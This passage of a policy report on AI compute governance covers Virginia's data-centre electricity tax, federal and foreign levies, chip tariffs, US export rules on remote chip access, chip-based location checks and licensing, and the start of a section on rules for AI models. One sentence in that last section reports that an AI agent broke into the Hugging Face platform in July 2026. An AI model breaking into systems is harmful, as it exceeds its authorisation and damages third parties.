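Shared cost increases have become large in the area served by PJM, which runs the grid for Virginia and a dozen other states. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year. The price per megawatt per day rose from $28.92 for 2024/25 to $269.92 for 2025/26, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJMs Capacity Market* (2026), and the latest auction cleared at $325.00 even with a temporary price cap. PJM's independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the charges in the last four auctions, or 46 percent, to data centres, Utility Dive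 reports.

The monitor also estimated that data centres accounted in this way for $10.48 of the $116.53 per megawatt-hour wholesale price of power in the first seven months of 2026 (Utility Dive, 2026). If utilities passed all of it on, a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10.50 more a month. The estimate includes data centres that PJM expects as well as existing ones, so some of the money pays for demand that may never arrive. It leaves out data centres' effect on energy prices and transmission costs.

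Forecasts also show household costs rising. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modelled the Texas grid with all 371 data-centre projects announced there, a total of 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. They had the model build the cheapest mix of plants and power lines, then calculated the effect on household bills. Residential costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in the peak season, or about $16 a month for the same household. Higher wholesale prices caused 68 percent of the increase, and charges for new transmission lines caused the rest. The increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on the weather year, and fell to 0.92 cents when developers could build gas plants beside the data centres. The scenario assumes that every announced project opens, which seems unlikely, but in the model even a quarter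 of the load caused more than half of the wholesale increase.

Virginia's legislature commissioned a forecast in 2024 from its audit commission, JLARC. The resulting report, *Data Centers in Virginia*, projects that the state's power demand will double within ten years if nothing constrains it. The commission estimated that customers of Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, would pay $14 to $37 more a month by 2040, according to Axios' *The data center boom could raise your power bill* (2025).

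Together, the studies suggest that new demand lowers bills when the grid has spare capacity and raises them when supply is tight. Supply now seems tight in much of the United States.

### Virginia's tax

The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), part of the state budget, taxes data centres at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to the end of June 2028. It covers facilities that mainly store, manage and process data and have at least one megawatt of electrical and cooling capacity. It excludes buildings whose main function is to provide internet access or communication services.

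Utilities add the tax to a data centre's bill as a separate line and pass the money to the State Corporation Commission, which regulates them. Data centres that generate their own power also owe the tax on that power, which removes the most obvious way to avoid it. They report their usage to the state's environmental department every quarter and pay monthly. Wind and solar power get no discount (National Law Review, 2026).

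The state can keep up to $600 million a year. Anything above that, minus administrative costs, goes into a fund that refunds operators in proportion to the tax they paid. At 1.1 cents per kWh, data centres reach the limit when they use 54.5 TWh in a year, an average draw of 6.2 gigawatts. If they used 60 TWh, they would pay $660 million and get about $60 million back, so the effective rate would be 1.0 cent per kWh. At 109 TWh, it would be 0.55 cents.

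TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* calls Virginia's electricity tax Pigouvian, or corrective, because electricity is a reasonable proxy for the harm data centres may do. National Law Review interprets the refunds and the expiry date as signs that legislators wanted just enough money to balance the budget. The design supports the second interpretation. A corrective tax should not get lighter as the harm grows, but the refunds lower this one when electricity use is high. It also charges solar power at the full rate, which a tax aimed at pollution would not do.

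Virginia has already allocated the revenue from its data centre energy tax and expects it to go to education and health care, according to WVTF's *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million* (2026). Yancey (2026) warns in the Cardinal News column *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates* that this could give the state a stake in seeing more data centres built. If data centres' heavy power use makes health insurance cheaper for 200,000 people, a governor has a reason to want that use to continue.

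The first collection, in September, brought in $25 million. Officials expected at least $90 million for the two months it covered once utilities with older payment systems caught up. October added $66.5 million, for a total of $91.4 million (Schmidt 2026, *Virginia runs $394 million ahead of revenue forecast through October*). The state still projects $600 million by the end of June, which requires almost $64 million a month from November on.

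Whether that is realistic depends on which months of power use the October payments cover. If the $91.4 million is the tax for July and August alone, data centres are using about 50 TWh a year, and the tax would raise close to $550 million a year. If it also covers all of September, they are using 33 TWh a year, and the tax would raise about $365 million. Both rates are far above the 21.4 TWh that the Harvard researchers found, but they counted only the largest sites and their year ended in April 2025.

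The tax was part of a bargain in which data centres kept a much larger tax break, an exemption from sales tax on computer equipment. Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026) reports that the exemption saved them an average of $811.5 million a year from fiscal 2021 to 2025. Legislative staff estimated that the business it attracted returned 22 cents in state taxes for each dollar of the tax break, not counting local taxes. The cost is rising fast. Data centres bought $33.2 billion of exempt equipment and software in fiscal 2025, according to the law firm Holland & Knight on Mondaq. At Virginia's sales tax rates of 5.3 to 6 percent, the exemption on those purchases was worth $1.8 billion to $2 billion, about three times what the electricity tax can raise. Virginia therefore taxes the electricity that runs a data centre's chips but not the purchase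 of new ones. A legislative subcommittee will recommend possible changes by 15 December 2026.

### Salinas, Warren and Alberta

Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, has proposed charging data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour nationwide. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (2026), her bill, covers facilities that mainly hold equipment for processing, storing or sending digital information and have a capacity or peak load above 1 megawatt. The charge has no expiry date, no cap and no exemption for telecommunications. Together with the state's own tax, it would bring the total for a data centre in Virginia to 2.1 cents per kilowatt-hour until the state tax expires.

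Data centres used about 4.5 percent of American electricity in 2024, according to Watten and colleagues, which is roughly 180 TWh. The tax would have raised about $1.8 billion on that, and it would raise far more if data centres reach the 9 to 17 percent share that EPRI projects for 2030. Salinas would divide the money equally among five funds, for conservation land, affordable housing, toxic waste clean-up, highways and loan guarantees for new energy technology. None of it would go directly to lowering power bills, which is odd in a year when bills were a major issue in the midterm elections.

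Senator Elizabeth Warren has made the most prominent case for an excise on data-centre energy, but with little detail. In a *Time* article republished by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), she wrote that "the bigger the data center, the more they pay", without giving a rate. Any flat tax per kilowatt-hour fits that description, since larger sites use more power. She could also mean that larger sites should pay a higher rate per kilowatt-hour, which would have different effects. She would use the tax to help families recover some of the gains from AI and, as Jacobs notes, also presents it as an answer to rising utility bills.

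From 31 December 2026, the Canadian province of Alberta will charge a 2 percent levy on the computer hardware of data centres that connect to the grid and draw at least 75 megawatts, according to a legal note on Mondaq. The grid operator applies its rules for large loads at the same threshold. It limited new large connections to 1,200 megawatts through 2028, while developers had asked for more than 16,000.

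Companies can deduct the whole levy from their Alberta corporate income tax. The levy on $1 billion of chips is $20 million, and at Alberta's 8 percent corporate rate, a company with $250 million of taxable profit in the province would get all of it back. In practice, the levy collects tax early from companies that aren't yet profitable there. It does little to reduce power use, since a company owes the same on a chip that runs all year as on one that sits idle. A data centre that makes its own power and never connects to the grid owes nothing, although most large sites want a connection as a backup.

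### Cryptocurrency mining and the Nordic countries

In March 2023 President Biden's budget proposed taxing the electricity used in another kind of computing, cryptocurrency mining, in which companies run chips to earn new digital coins. The tax would have started at 10 percent of the cost of the electricity and risen to 30 percent in the third year, and it would have covered power that miners generated themselves. The administration argued that miners didn't pay for the pollution and higher energy prices they caused. Biden proposed the tax again the following year, but Congress never passed it.

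Cryptocurrency mining is easier to single out than AI because its chips usually do nothing else. Electricity is also a much larger share of miners' costs than of AI companies' costs, so the proposed 30 percent tax would have hurt miners badly. A president proposed this punitive rate for an unpopular use of power and still failed to get it through Congress.

The Nordic countries used to give data centres a discount on electricity tax, and some have withdrawn it. Sweden introduced its discount in 2017 and ended it in July 2023. The rate for data centres rose from about 0.6 öre per kilowatt-hour to the ordinary 39 öre, between 3 and 4 US cents. For a site drawing 1 gigawatt, the annual tax would rise from about $5 million to more than $300 million. Norway's government announced in 2022 that it would end its own discount. These changes cost data centres more than Virginia's tax, but they were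 politically easier to defend because they returned data centres to the rate many other users pay instead of imposing a special tax.

### What a tax would cost a 1-gigawatt site

A site that draws 1 gigawatt all year uses 8.76 TWh. In Virginia it would owe $96 million in tax on that electricity, before any refund.

That sum is small relative to the cost of these sites. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $50 billion to $60 billion to build. Spreading the lower figure evenly over five years gives $10 billion a year. Electricity adds about $1.0 billion at the average PJM wholesale price for early 2026, for a yearly cost of roughly $11 billion. This estimate overstates the yearly cost of the buildings, which will last longer than five years, but leaves out staff, repairs and interest.

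| Tax on a 1-gigawatt site | Rate per kWh | Tax per year | Share of yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salinas's bill | 1 cent | $88 million | 0.8% |
| Virginia's tax | 1.1 cents | $96 million | 0.9% |
| 30 percent of the electricity cost, as Biden proposed for crypto mining | 3.5 cents | $306 million | 2.8% |
| Rate that adds 10 percent to yearly costs | 12.6 cents | $1.1 billion | 10% |

Virginia's tax adds about 9 percent to the site's wholesale power cost and less than 1 percent to its total cost. To raise the total cost by 10 percent, Virginia would need a rate of 12.6 cents, which is more than eleven times the current rate and higher than the wholesale price of the electricity. If the site's total yearly cost were half as high, the rate would still have to be 6.3 cents.

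A company is unlikely to cancel a $50 billion project over $96 million a year, so the tax should be a stable source of revenue. But a tax this small will do little to correct harm, because it will barely change how much power anyone uses. The carbon damage alone would justify a rate five or six times higher. The effect on PJM's prices is harder to turn into a rate, but if data centres use a tenth of the region's electricity, making them cover what the monitor says they add to everyone else's capacity costs would take a tax of more than 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. A corrective tax on that scale would come close to the 10 percent line in the table, and no legislator has proposed one.

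### High-wattage chips and larger sites

A flat tax on electricity doesn't single out powerful chips, and it even favours them. Two chips that draw 350 watts each are taxed the same as one that draws 700. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so at full load it costs 0.77 cents an hour in Virginia tax. One of Nvidia's Blackwell chips draws up to 1,200 watts and costs 1.32 cents, but it does about 2.5 times as many operations in that hour, so its tax per operation is about a third lower.

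A tax meant to discourage the most powerful AI chips could charge a higher rate for chips that draw more than, say, 1,000 watts. A data centre could then avoid the higher rate by replacing each Blackwell chip with two or three H100s, which would use almost 50 percent more electricity to do the same number of operations. The tax would therefore penalise the more efficient chip and increase pollution. It would also need a legal definition of a chip, which manufacturers could exploit, since Blackwell already joins two large pieces of silicon in one package. A minimum efficiency standard would avoid penalising the more efficient chip, but it would still need that definition.

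A rate that rises with the size of the site is easier to run, because the meter already measures size. A state might charge 1 cent on the first 100 megawatts and 3 cents on the rest. Small operators would pay less than under a flat 3-cent rate, and the largest companies, which can most easily afford the tax, would pay most of it. Public Citizen suggests similar size classes, with one for sites of 20 to 100 megawatts and another for hyperscalers above that. Companies could avoid the higher rate by building five 100-megawatt sites instead of one 500-megawatt site, so the law would have to count sites with the same owner or customer together.

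The size of a site's demand is also a poor guide to the harm it causes. In the Texas model, Zhou and colleagues added 5 gigawatts of demand at different places on the existing grid, without building anything new. This left 34.5 gigawatt-hours of demand unserved over the season in Houston and 18,700 in Childress, a small town in north Texas, more than 500 times as much. Even 0.5 gigawatts in Childress left more demand unserved than 5 gigawatts in Houston. A corrective tax should therefore vary by place, and probably by hour, since power is scarcest on hot afternoons. Neither Virginia nor Salinas does this.

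### Charging for reserved capacity

Regulators can also make data centres pay through electricity tariffs, the prices that utilities charge. In November 2025 Virginia's regulators approved a separate rate category for the largest users (Camacho 2025, *Virginia to treat data centers differently on the grid*). From January 2027 these customers must pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity they contract for and 60 percent of the generation, according to the American Action Forum's *Virginia's New Data Center Electricity Rate Class*.

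Suppose a developer contracts for 1 gigawatt and the utility builds lines and plants to supply it, but AI demand disappoints and the site uses only 300 megawatts. Under the tariff, the developer still pays for 850 megawatts of wires and 600 megawatts of generation. Under an electricity excise, its payments would fall by 70 percent, and other customers would have to pay for the idle equipment. The tariff is therefore better protection against a bust. It also encourages developers to request only the power they need. Many now apply to several utilities for the same project.

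The tariff and the excise also send the money to different places. Tariff payments reduce what other customers owe the utility, without legislators deciding how to spend them. Virginia's regulators estimated that one legislative proposal to shift costs onto data centres would take $5.54 off a typical $170 monthly Dominion bill and raise the largest users' bills by 15 percent, according to Real Radio 804. The excise could do more for households if the state gave them the revenue, but the state has chosen to spend it on other things. Split among Virginia's roughly 3.4 million households, $600 million a year would be worth nearly $15 a month to each.

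Tariffs are limited, though, because they mostly recover the cost of equipment. In 2026 Virginia's regulators also ordered data centres to pay for certain new transmission lines that their projects require, as Fox 5 DC's *Virginia orders data centers to pay for new transmission infrastructure* reports. That addresses the source of 32 percent of the household increase in the Texas model. The other 68 percent came from data centres bidding up the wholesale price, which every customer pays, and charging for power lines can't reverse that. New generation would help, and so would an excise if the government spent the revenue on bill relief.

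Congress is leaning towards the tariff approach. In November 2026 the Senate voted 62 to 33 for the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would have federal regulators make data centres above 20 megawatts bear more of the cost of grid expansion, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*. It would also protect other customers from paying for projects that fail, according to The Standard's *US Congress gets first post-'Blue Wave' crack at data centers*. The House has not yet acted on the bill. The bill would also speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, which some Democrats fear would lead to more data centres.

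## The case for controlling chips and data-centre hardware

A tax makes computing more expensive, but anyone willing to pay can carry on. A *hardware control* is a stricter policy that limits who may buy, hold or use chips above a set performance, or requires chips to contain certain functions. The United States has relied on such controls since October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. In November 2026 it extended them to companies that rent chips abroad.

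### Why advocates start with chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for these controls. Its nineteen authors, from OpenAI, research institutes and universities, compare the inputs needed to build a model. Data, algorithms and trained models are files that people can easily copy and nobody can take back once they spread. Chips are physical objects, and the best ones are hard to make.

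Large AI projects are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of power. Governments can keep chips from particular buyers because sellers can refuse to supply them. Chips are also easy to count, and their performance is easy to measure. Very few companies supply them, and as of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world made the most advanced generations. Sastry and colleagues argue that a government could use these properties to see who can train powerful models, to steer computing towards uses it favours, and to stop people who break its rules.

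The case for hardware controls is strongest at the point of sale, because a customs officer can count the chips in a crate, but it is much harder to know later what those chips are computing, or for whom. Sastry and colleagues write that computing power can be easily measured, reported and verified. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) is less confident, having found that the rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain all relied on figures that developers reported themselves. The seller's power to refuse also ends with the sale, though a chip can stay in service for years and pass between many users. Most hardware policy in 2026 is an attempt to extend control beyond the sale.

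### The November 2026 rule on remote access

US export rules already stopped companies based in China from buying the most advanced chips, but were much less clear about Chinese companies that rented the same chips in a third country. The Commerce Department responded with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November.

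A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies based in China, Macau or 21 other countries under US arms embargoes. Aggregate TPP is the combined total processing performance of all the chips involved. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is about 750 H100s, the figure also given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). For Blackwell chips, at 40,000 each, the limit would be 300.

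This is a small amount of computing by industry standards. The 750 H100s would draw about half a megawatt, while companies are building 1,000-megawatt sites. At peak speed, they could repeat GPT-3's training run in under five days but would need about five months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold at which the EU's AI Act places extra duties on a developer. Real clusters run well below their peak, so they would take longer. According to the law firm WilmerHale's briefing *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which no one ever enforced and which the new rule repeals, would have let companies ship more than twice this amount without a licence.

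The bureau counts capacity across *linked data centres*, meaning separate sites that share resources and workloads as if they were one. If an operator rents 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Singapore to Chinese customers, each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, well under the limit. If the operator runs the two sites as a single pool, the total is 12.7 million and its supplier needs a licence. The bureau also appears to add restricted customers together, so ten Chinese companies renting 100 H100s each from one data centre would exceed the limit.

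Before shipping, a supplier must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls one. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use. The checks also extend beyond the data centre's direct customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a licence is also required when a customer in an unrestricted country uses the chips to train models for a Chinese company, or to supply it with models.

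The duties continue after delivery. If an operator in Sweden buys chips for European customers and rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer two years later, the operator needs a US licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Operators already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems" that only rank, filter or suggest products or content, because the bureau believes they do not pose the same security threat. A Chinese online shop can therefore rent thousands of chips to choose which shoes to show its customers, provided the supplier files a report, but it loses the exemption if it uses them to generate new text or images. The exemption makes sense, but it means that enforcing a rule based on counting hardware still requires knowing what the hardware is used for.

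The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer wants them for. The bureau sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent to these countries will end up with prohibited users. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if their suppliers report the parties, product, TPP and quantity every month (National Law Review). According to Holland & Knight, chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless the transaction involves only preapproved companies.

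Chip factories anywhere in the world now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the US government has approved or authorised the company that designed them. Designers in Israel, an American ally, can't qualify as "authorised", so those without individual approval face immediate disruption. The United States can restrict chip designers even in friendly countries because almost every designer depends on the same few factories.

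### Whether the bureau had the authority

For nearly twenty years the bureau treated renting out computing power as a service, not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had also lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its legal powers to cover remote access. This suggests that the bureau did not already have those powers. The House passed the bill, but it has been stuck in the Senate for more than ten months.

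The bureau calls the rule a "logical extension" of existing controls and argues that it is still regulating hardware. If an operator switches its chips from a permitted use to a prohibited one, the bureau treats the switch as a transfer of the chips within the country, which requires a licence. This argument seems fairly strong for new shipments, since export law has long taken account of what a buyer will do with the goods. It is weaker for an operator that already owns its chips and signs a new customer, because the chips stay with the same owner.

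The bureau also reinterpreted an older rule, saying that it already applied whenever a Chinese company bought chips indirectly or used more than half of a data centre's computing. It invites companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these claims as significant but contestable. A data-centre operator that relied on the earlier guidance now has to decide whether to report conduct that its lawyers thought was legal.

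The rule's origins had little to do with the pace of AI progress. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). WilmerHale sees this as a sign of disagreement inside the government. The rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over ties to a Chinese executive. That executive used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Nvidia reinstated Huang eleven days later. Rivalry with China and a scandal are enough to explain the timing, and AI capabilities were advancing quickly at the time.

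### The January 2026 tariff

Governments can also tax chips based on their throughput instead of requiring licences for them. On 14 January 2026 President Trump ordered a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips and products containing them, under a 1962 law that lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The tariff applies to a chip only if its TPP and its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it can move data to and from memory, both fall within one of two narrow bands set out in White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026).

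| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Chip it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First band | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
| Second band | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | AMD MI325X |

An H100 has the same TPP as an H200, but its slower memory puts it outside the first band, so it is not taxed. A Blackwell chip has a far higher TPP than either and is also untaxed. A tax meant to discourage powerful computing would not be designed this way. The bands are written to single out two products without naming them.

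The exemptions narrow the tariff further, since it doesn't apply to chips for US data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, consumer electronics, factories or government. That leaves essentially only chips imported for re-export. Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to China if the government received 25 percent of the sales. Under a licensing policy issued the same week as the tariff, an independent laboratory in the United States must test each product before it goes to China. Because the chips are made abroad, the seller has to import them for the test and pay the tariff. The tariff on an H200 with a declared value of, for example, $30,000 would be $7,500. Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export the goods, but they can't reclaim this one. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government collects its share on import.

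So the tariff is closer to a fee for permission than to a compute tax. It also gives the government a financial stake in sales that its security policy treats as a risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that selling H200s increases China's ability to build better models and makes the rules harder to enforce. The other licence conditions address some of this concern, since the seller must show that American customers have enough supply and that the Chinese buyer has adequate security.

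The fee now applies to very few sales, because by late November Nvidia had told investors that it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China. Much larger sums are in the exempt category. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that computers worth $143.2 billion entered the United States in the first half of 2026 with almost no tariff paid. If companies had kept buying at the same rate, a 25 percent duty on all of them would have raised almost $36 billion in six months, more than the ten-year estimate for Senator Warner's depreciation bill.

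The Trump administration has considered ending the exemption. The January order asked the Commerce Department to report by 1 July on chips for American data centres, but the department still hadn't published the report as of late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). That same month, Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* relayed a Politico report about a second round of tariffs. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a quota letting each company import chips duty-free in proportion to the production it had promised to build in the United States, and officials suggested that the data-centre exemption might not survive. Lutnick has also said publicly that a broad chip tariff is coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to American manufacturing, according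 to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

A broad tariff would cost data centres far more than any of the electricity taxes. If chips and servers make up $30 billion of a $50 billion site, a 25 percent duty adds $7.5 billion to the cost of building it. Virginia would need 78 years to collect that much from the same site through its electricity tax. The industry's main objection is that it has nowhere else to buy the hardware. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost all AI chips, expects to have only about 30 percent of its most advanced capacity in Arizona even after it finishes building there. In the short run, the duty would mostly make American AI more expensive, which fits poorly with the government's national security justification for it.

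### Functions built into chips

Licensing relies on honest paperwork, so some advocates would rather get the evidence from the chip itself. Ansari reviewed 20 proposals for monitoring or enforcing rules through hardware and rated each as currently deployable, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), requiring research and development, or speculative.

Checking a chip's location is the best of these options. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it can't be in Beijing, which is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore. A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network traffic also causes delays. The H100 already contains a secure area that could sign the replies.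 Ansari cites an estimate that a system with a few dozen servers around the world would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Usage reporting, or metering, is further off. The chip would count its own operations, so that a regulator could check a developer's claim about how much compute a training run used. The H100 already has counters that could do this, but Nvidia built them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. A stronger design uses a separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters or leaves the chip. Nobody has shown a working prototype or knows how much this would slow the chip down. By one estimate, leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop metering and about 4 more years to get it into enough of the world's chips, so a programme that started now would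 finish between 2032 and the end of 2034.

With remote licensing, a chip works normally only while it holds a valid digital certificate, which an authority renews periodically. If the certificate expires, the chip slows down or stops. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, described a version in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1 percent of its normal performance. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, but using this kind of control against governments is different from using it commercially.

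| Function | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Location checks using software | Near-term |
| Location checks using tamper-resistant hardware | Requires research and development |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires research and development |
| Remote licensing that builds on existing security features | Near-term |
| Remote licensing that could withstand a hostile state | Requires research and development |
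| Disabling chips remotely | Requires research and development; politically speculative |

The chip functions that a treaty would need most are the least mature. Ansari also warns that time is short, because built-in controls are practical only while a few companies make all the best chips. Simpler tools, such as cloud companies' billing records, already work. Software that looks at power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but only in tests where nobody was trying to hide anything. Billing records may be enough for domestic rules on large, cooperative companies, without changing any chips.

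### Three bills in the defence package

Congress is close to requiring location checks. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include three chip bills in the annual defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so Scott's was the last approval needed.

- The **Chip Security Act** would direct the Commerce Department to require a location or inventory tracking mechanism for advanced AI chips that go abroad.
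- The **AI Overwatch Act** would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also contains provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies.
- The **MATCH Act** would further restrict the chipmaking machines that companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan can sell to China. American officials would first negotiate with allied governments and then apply the controls beyond US borders.

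None of these measures is law yet. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill and the president has to sign it, and the White House often asks for changes at this stage. But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution think tank told Marketplace (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in it because he wants the military spending. Before news of Scott's approval, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of these measures would pass at up to 65 percent, and it is probably higher now.

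A year earlier Nvidia, with White House support, had persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure from the defence bill. The scandal did much to change the mood. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes it as fuelling a bipartisan push for tighter export controls. If the AI Overwatch Act passes with its remote-access provisions intact, it could settle much of the argument about the November rule, because Congress would be giving the government at least some of the authority that lawyers doubt it has.

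### Cost, security, privacy and lost sales

The chip industry first objected that tracking might not work, with a group that includes Nvidia calling the technology untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, Nvidia then announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show US auditors where processors are. This largely answers the objection for basic location tracking, but it doesn't show that tracking would work against a government that controls the building the chips are in, a problem that Ansari says needs years of research.

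The added silicon would be cheap. One design for remote licensing spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Compliance is the larger expense. A data-centre operator has to learn who owns its customers and sometimes who its customers' customers are. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may give operators no right to this information. Sastry and colleagues would limit the burden by exempting small-scale and non-AI computing. The November rule partly does this, since a data centre that rents a few dozen chips to Chinese customers stays far below the limit, though its suppliers still have to ask.

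The security objection is more serious for remote licensing than for location checks. A thief or a spy would want to control a mechanism that lets a government switch off chips, and hospitals and banks may run on the same chips as AI laboratories. The secure areas in ordinary processors have a poor record, and researchers have repeatedly found ways into Intel's. Some of the protection is also permanently wired into the chip, so if its encryption became obsolete, the owner would have to replace the hardware. Ansari proposes a lower standard. Nuclear inspectors only need seals that show when someone has broken them, and the same might be enough for chips.

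This works for inspection but not for an off-switch, where the bigger difficulty is political. Few countries would build their economies on chips that Washington could turn off, and proposals to share the switch among several governments exist only in outline. Even without an off-switch, the November rule gives a US agency a say over which customers a data centre in Brazil or Sweden can serve. *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that foreign governments were already wary of the Remote Access Security Act.

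The effect on privacy depends largely on what the control measures. A location check reveals only where a chip is. Metering reveals how much a company computes, which a competitor would like to know. Checking what a training run involved would mean inspecting the customer's code or data, since the techniques for verifying this without inspection aren't ready. Sastry and colleagues list personal privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and the concentration of power among the risks of their own proposal. They would use preventive controls only where the danger justifies them, and periodically review the list of controlled technology.

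Lost sales matter less to Nvidia than the political debate suggests, at least for now. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China. It earned $2.4 billion there in the three months to October, but from chips less advanced than the Blackwell class that the AI Overwatch Act would block. On the day the November rule came out, Trump said that selling these less advanced chips was good. ASML has more to lose, because it expects about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China. Lobbying by ASML or its allies seems to have had some effect. An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have banned companies like ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the current version lets them do so with US permission.

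The American Action Forum, a think tank, argues that limits on remote access would also slow innovation in the United States. A longer-term worry is that Chinese customers who can't buy American chips will fund the development of Chinese ones, and the United States will lose both sales and leverage. Supporters of the MATCH Act reply that China can't build competitive chips without the chipmaking machines the Act would restrict. That is a reasonable argument, but it moves the burden onto the Dutch and Japanese governments, whose companies would give up the sales.

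## The case for regulating models and their behaviour

The same chips can rank products for an online shop or train a model that breaks into computer networks, so the US rule on renting chips abroad had to make an exception for online shops. *Behaviour rules* are laws that instead target what models can do, or how developers test them, report problems and correct them. The European Union and California already have such rules in force, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

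### Why start with the model

Harm comes from what a system does, which often can't be inferred from its hardware. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Chip counts and electricity readings probably would not have distinguished the agent from any other AI workload.

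Some harmful systems are also small. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). People can run image generators on a home computer. A gaming PC that draws 500 watts uses 12 kilowatt-hours in a day, so even if Virginia extended its data-centre tax to homes, the tax on a full day of making such images would be 13 cents.

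Most large computing jobs, such as streaming films and forecasting the weather, are harmless. A tax on electricity or data-centre receipts applies to them anyway, while rules on model behaviour can exempt them and focus on the few companies whose models could do serious damage.

A company also can't escape a behaviour rule by moving its servers. The EU's law applies to models that companies offer in Europe, wherever the models were trained. New York's law covers the most powerful models developed, deployed or operated in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. This advantage shrinks when a developer lets anyone download its model, because the developer then has no service to withdraw.

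### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act covers *general-purpose* models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks. Companies that offer one in Europe must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they trained it on, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control.

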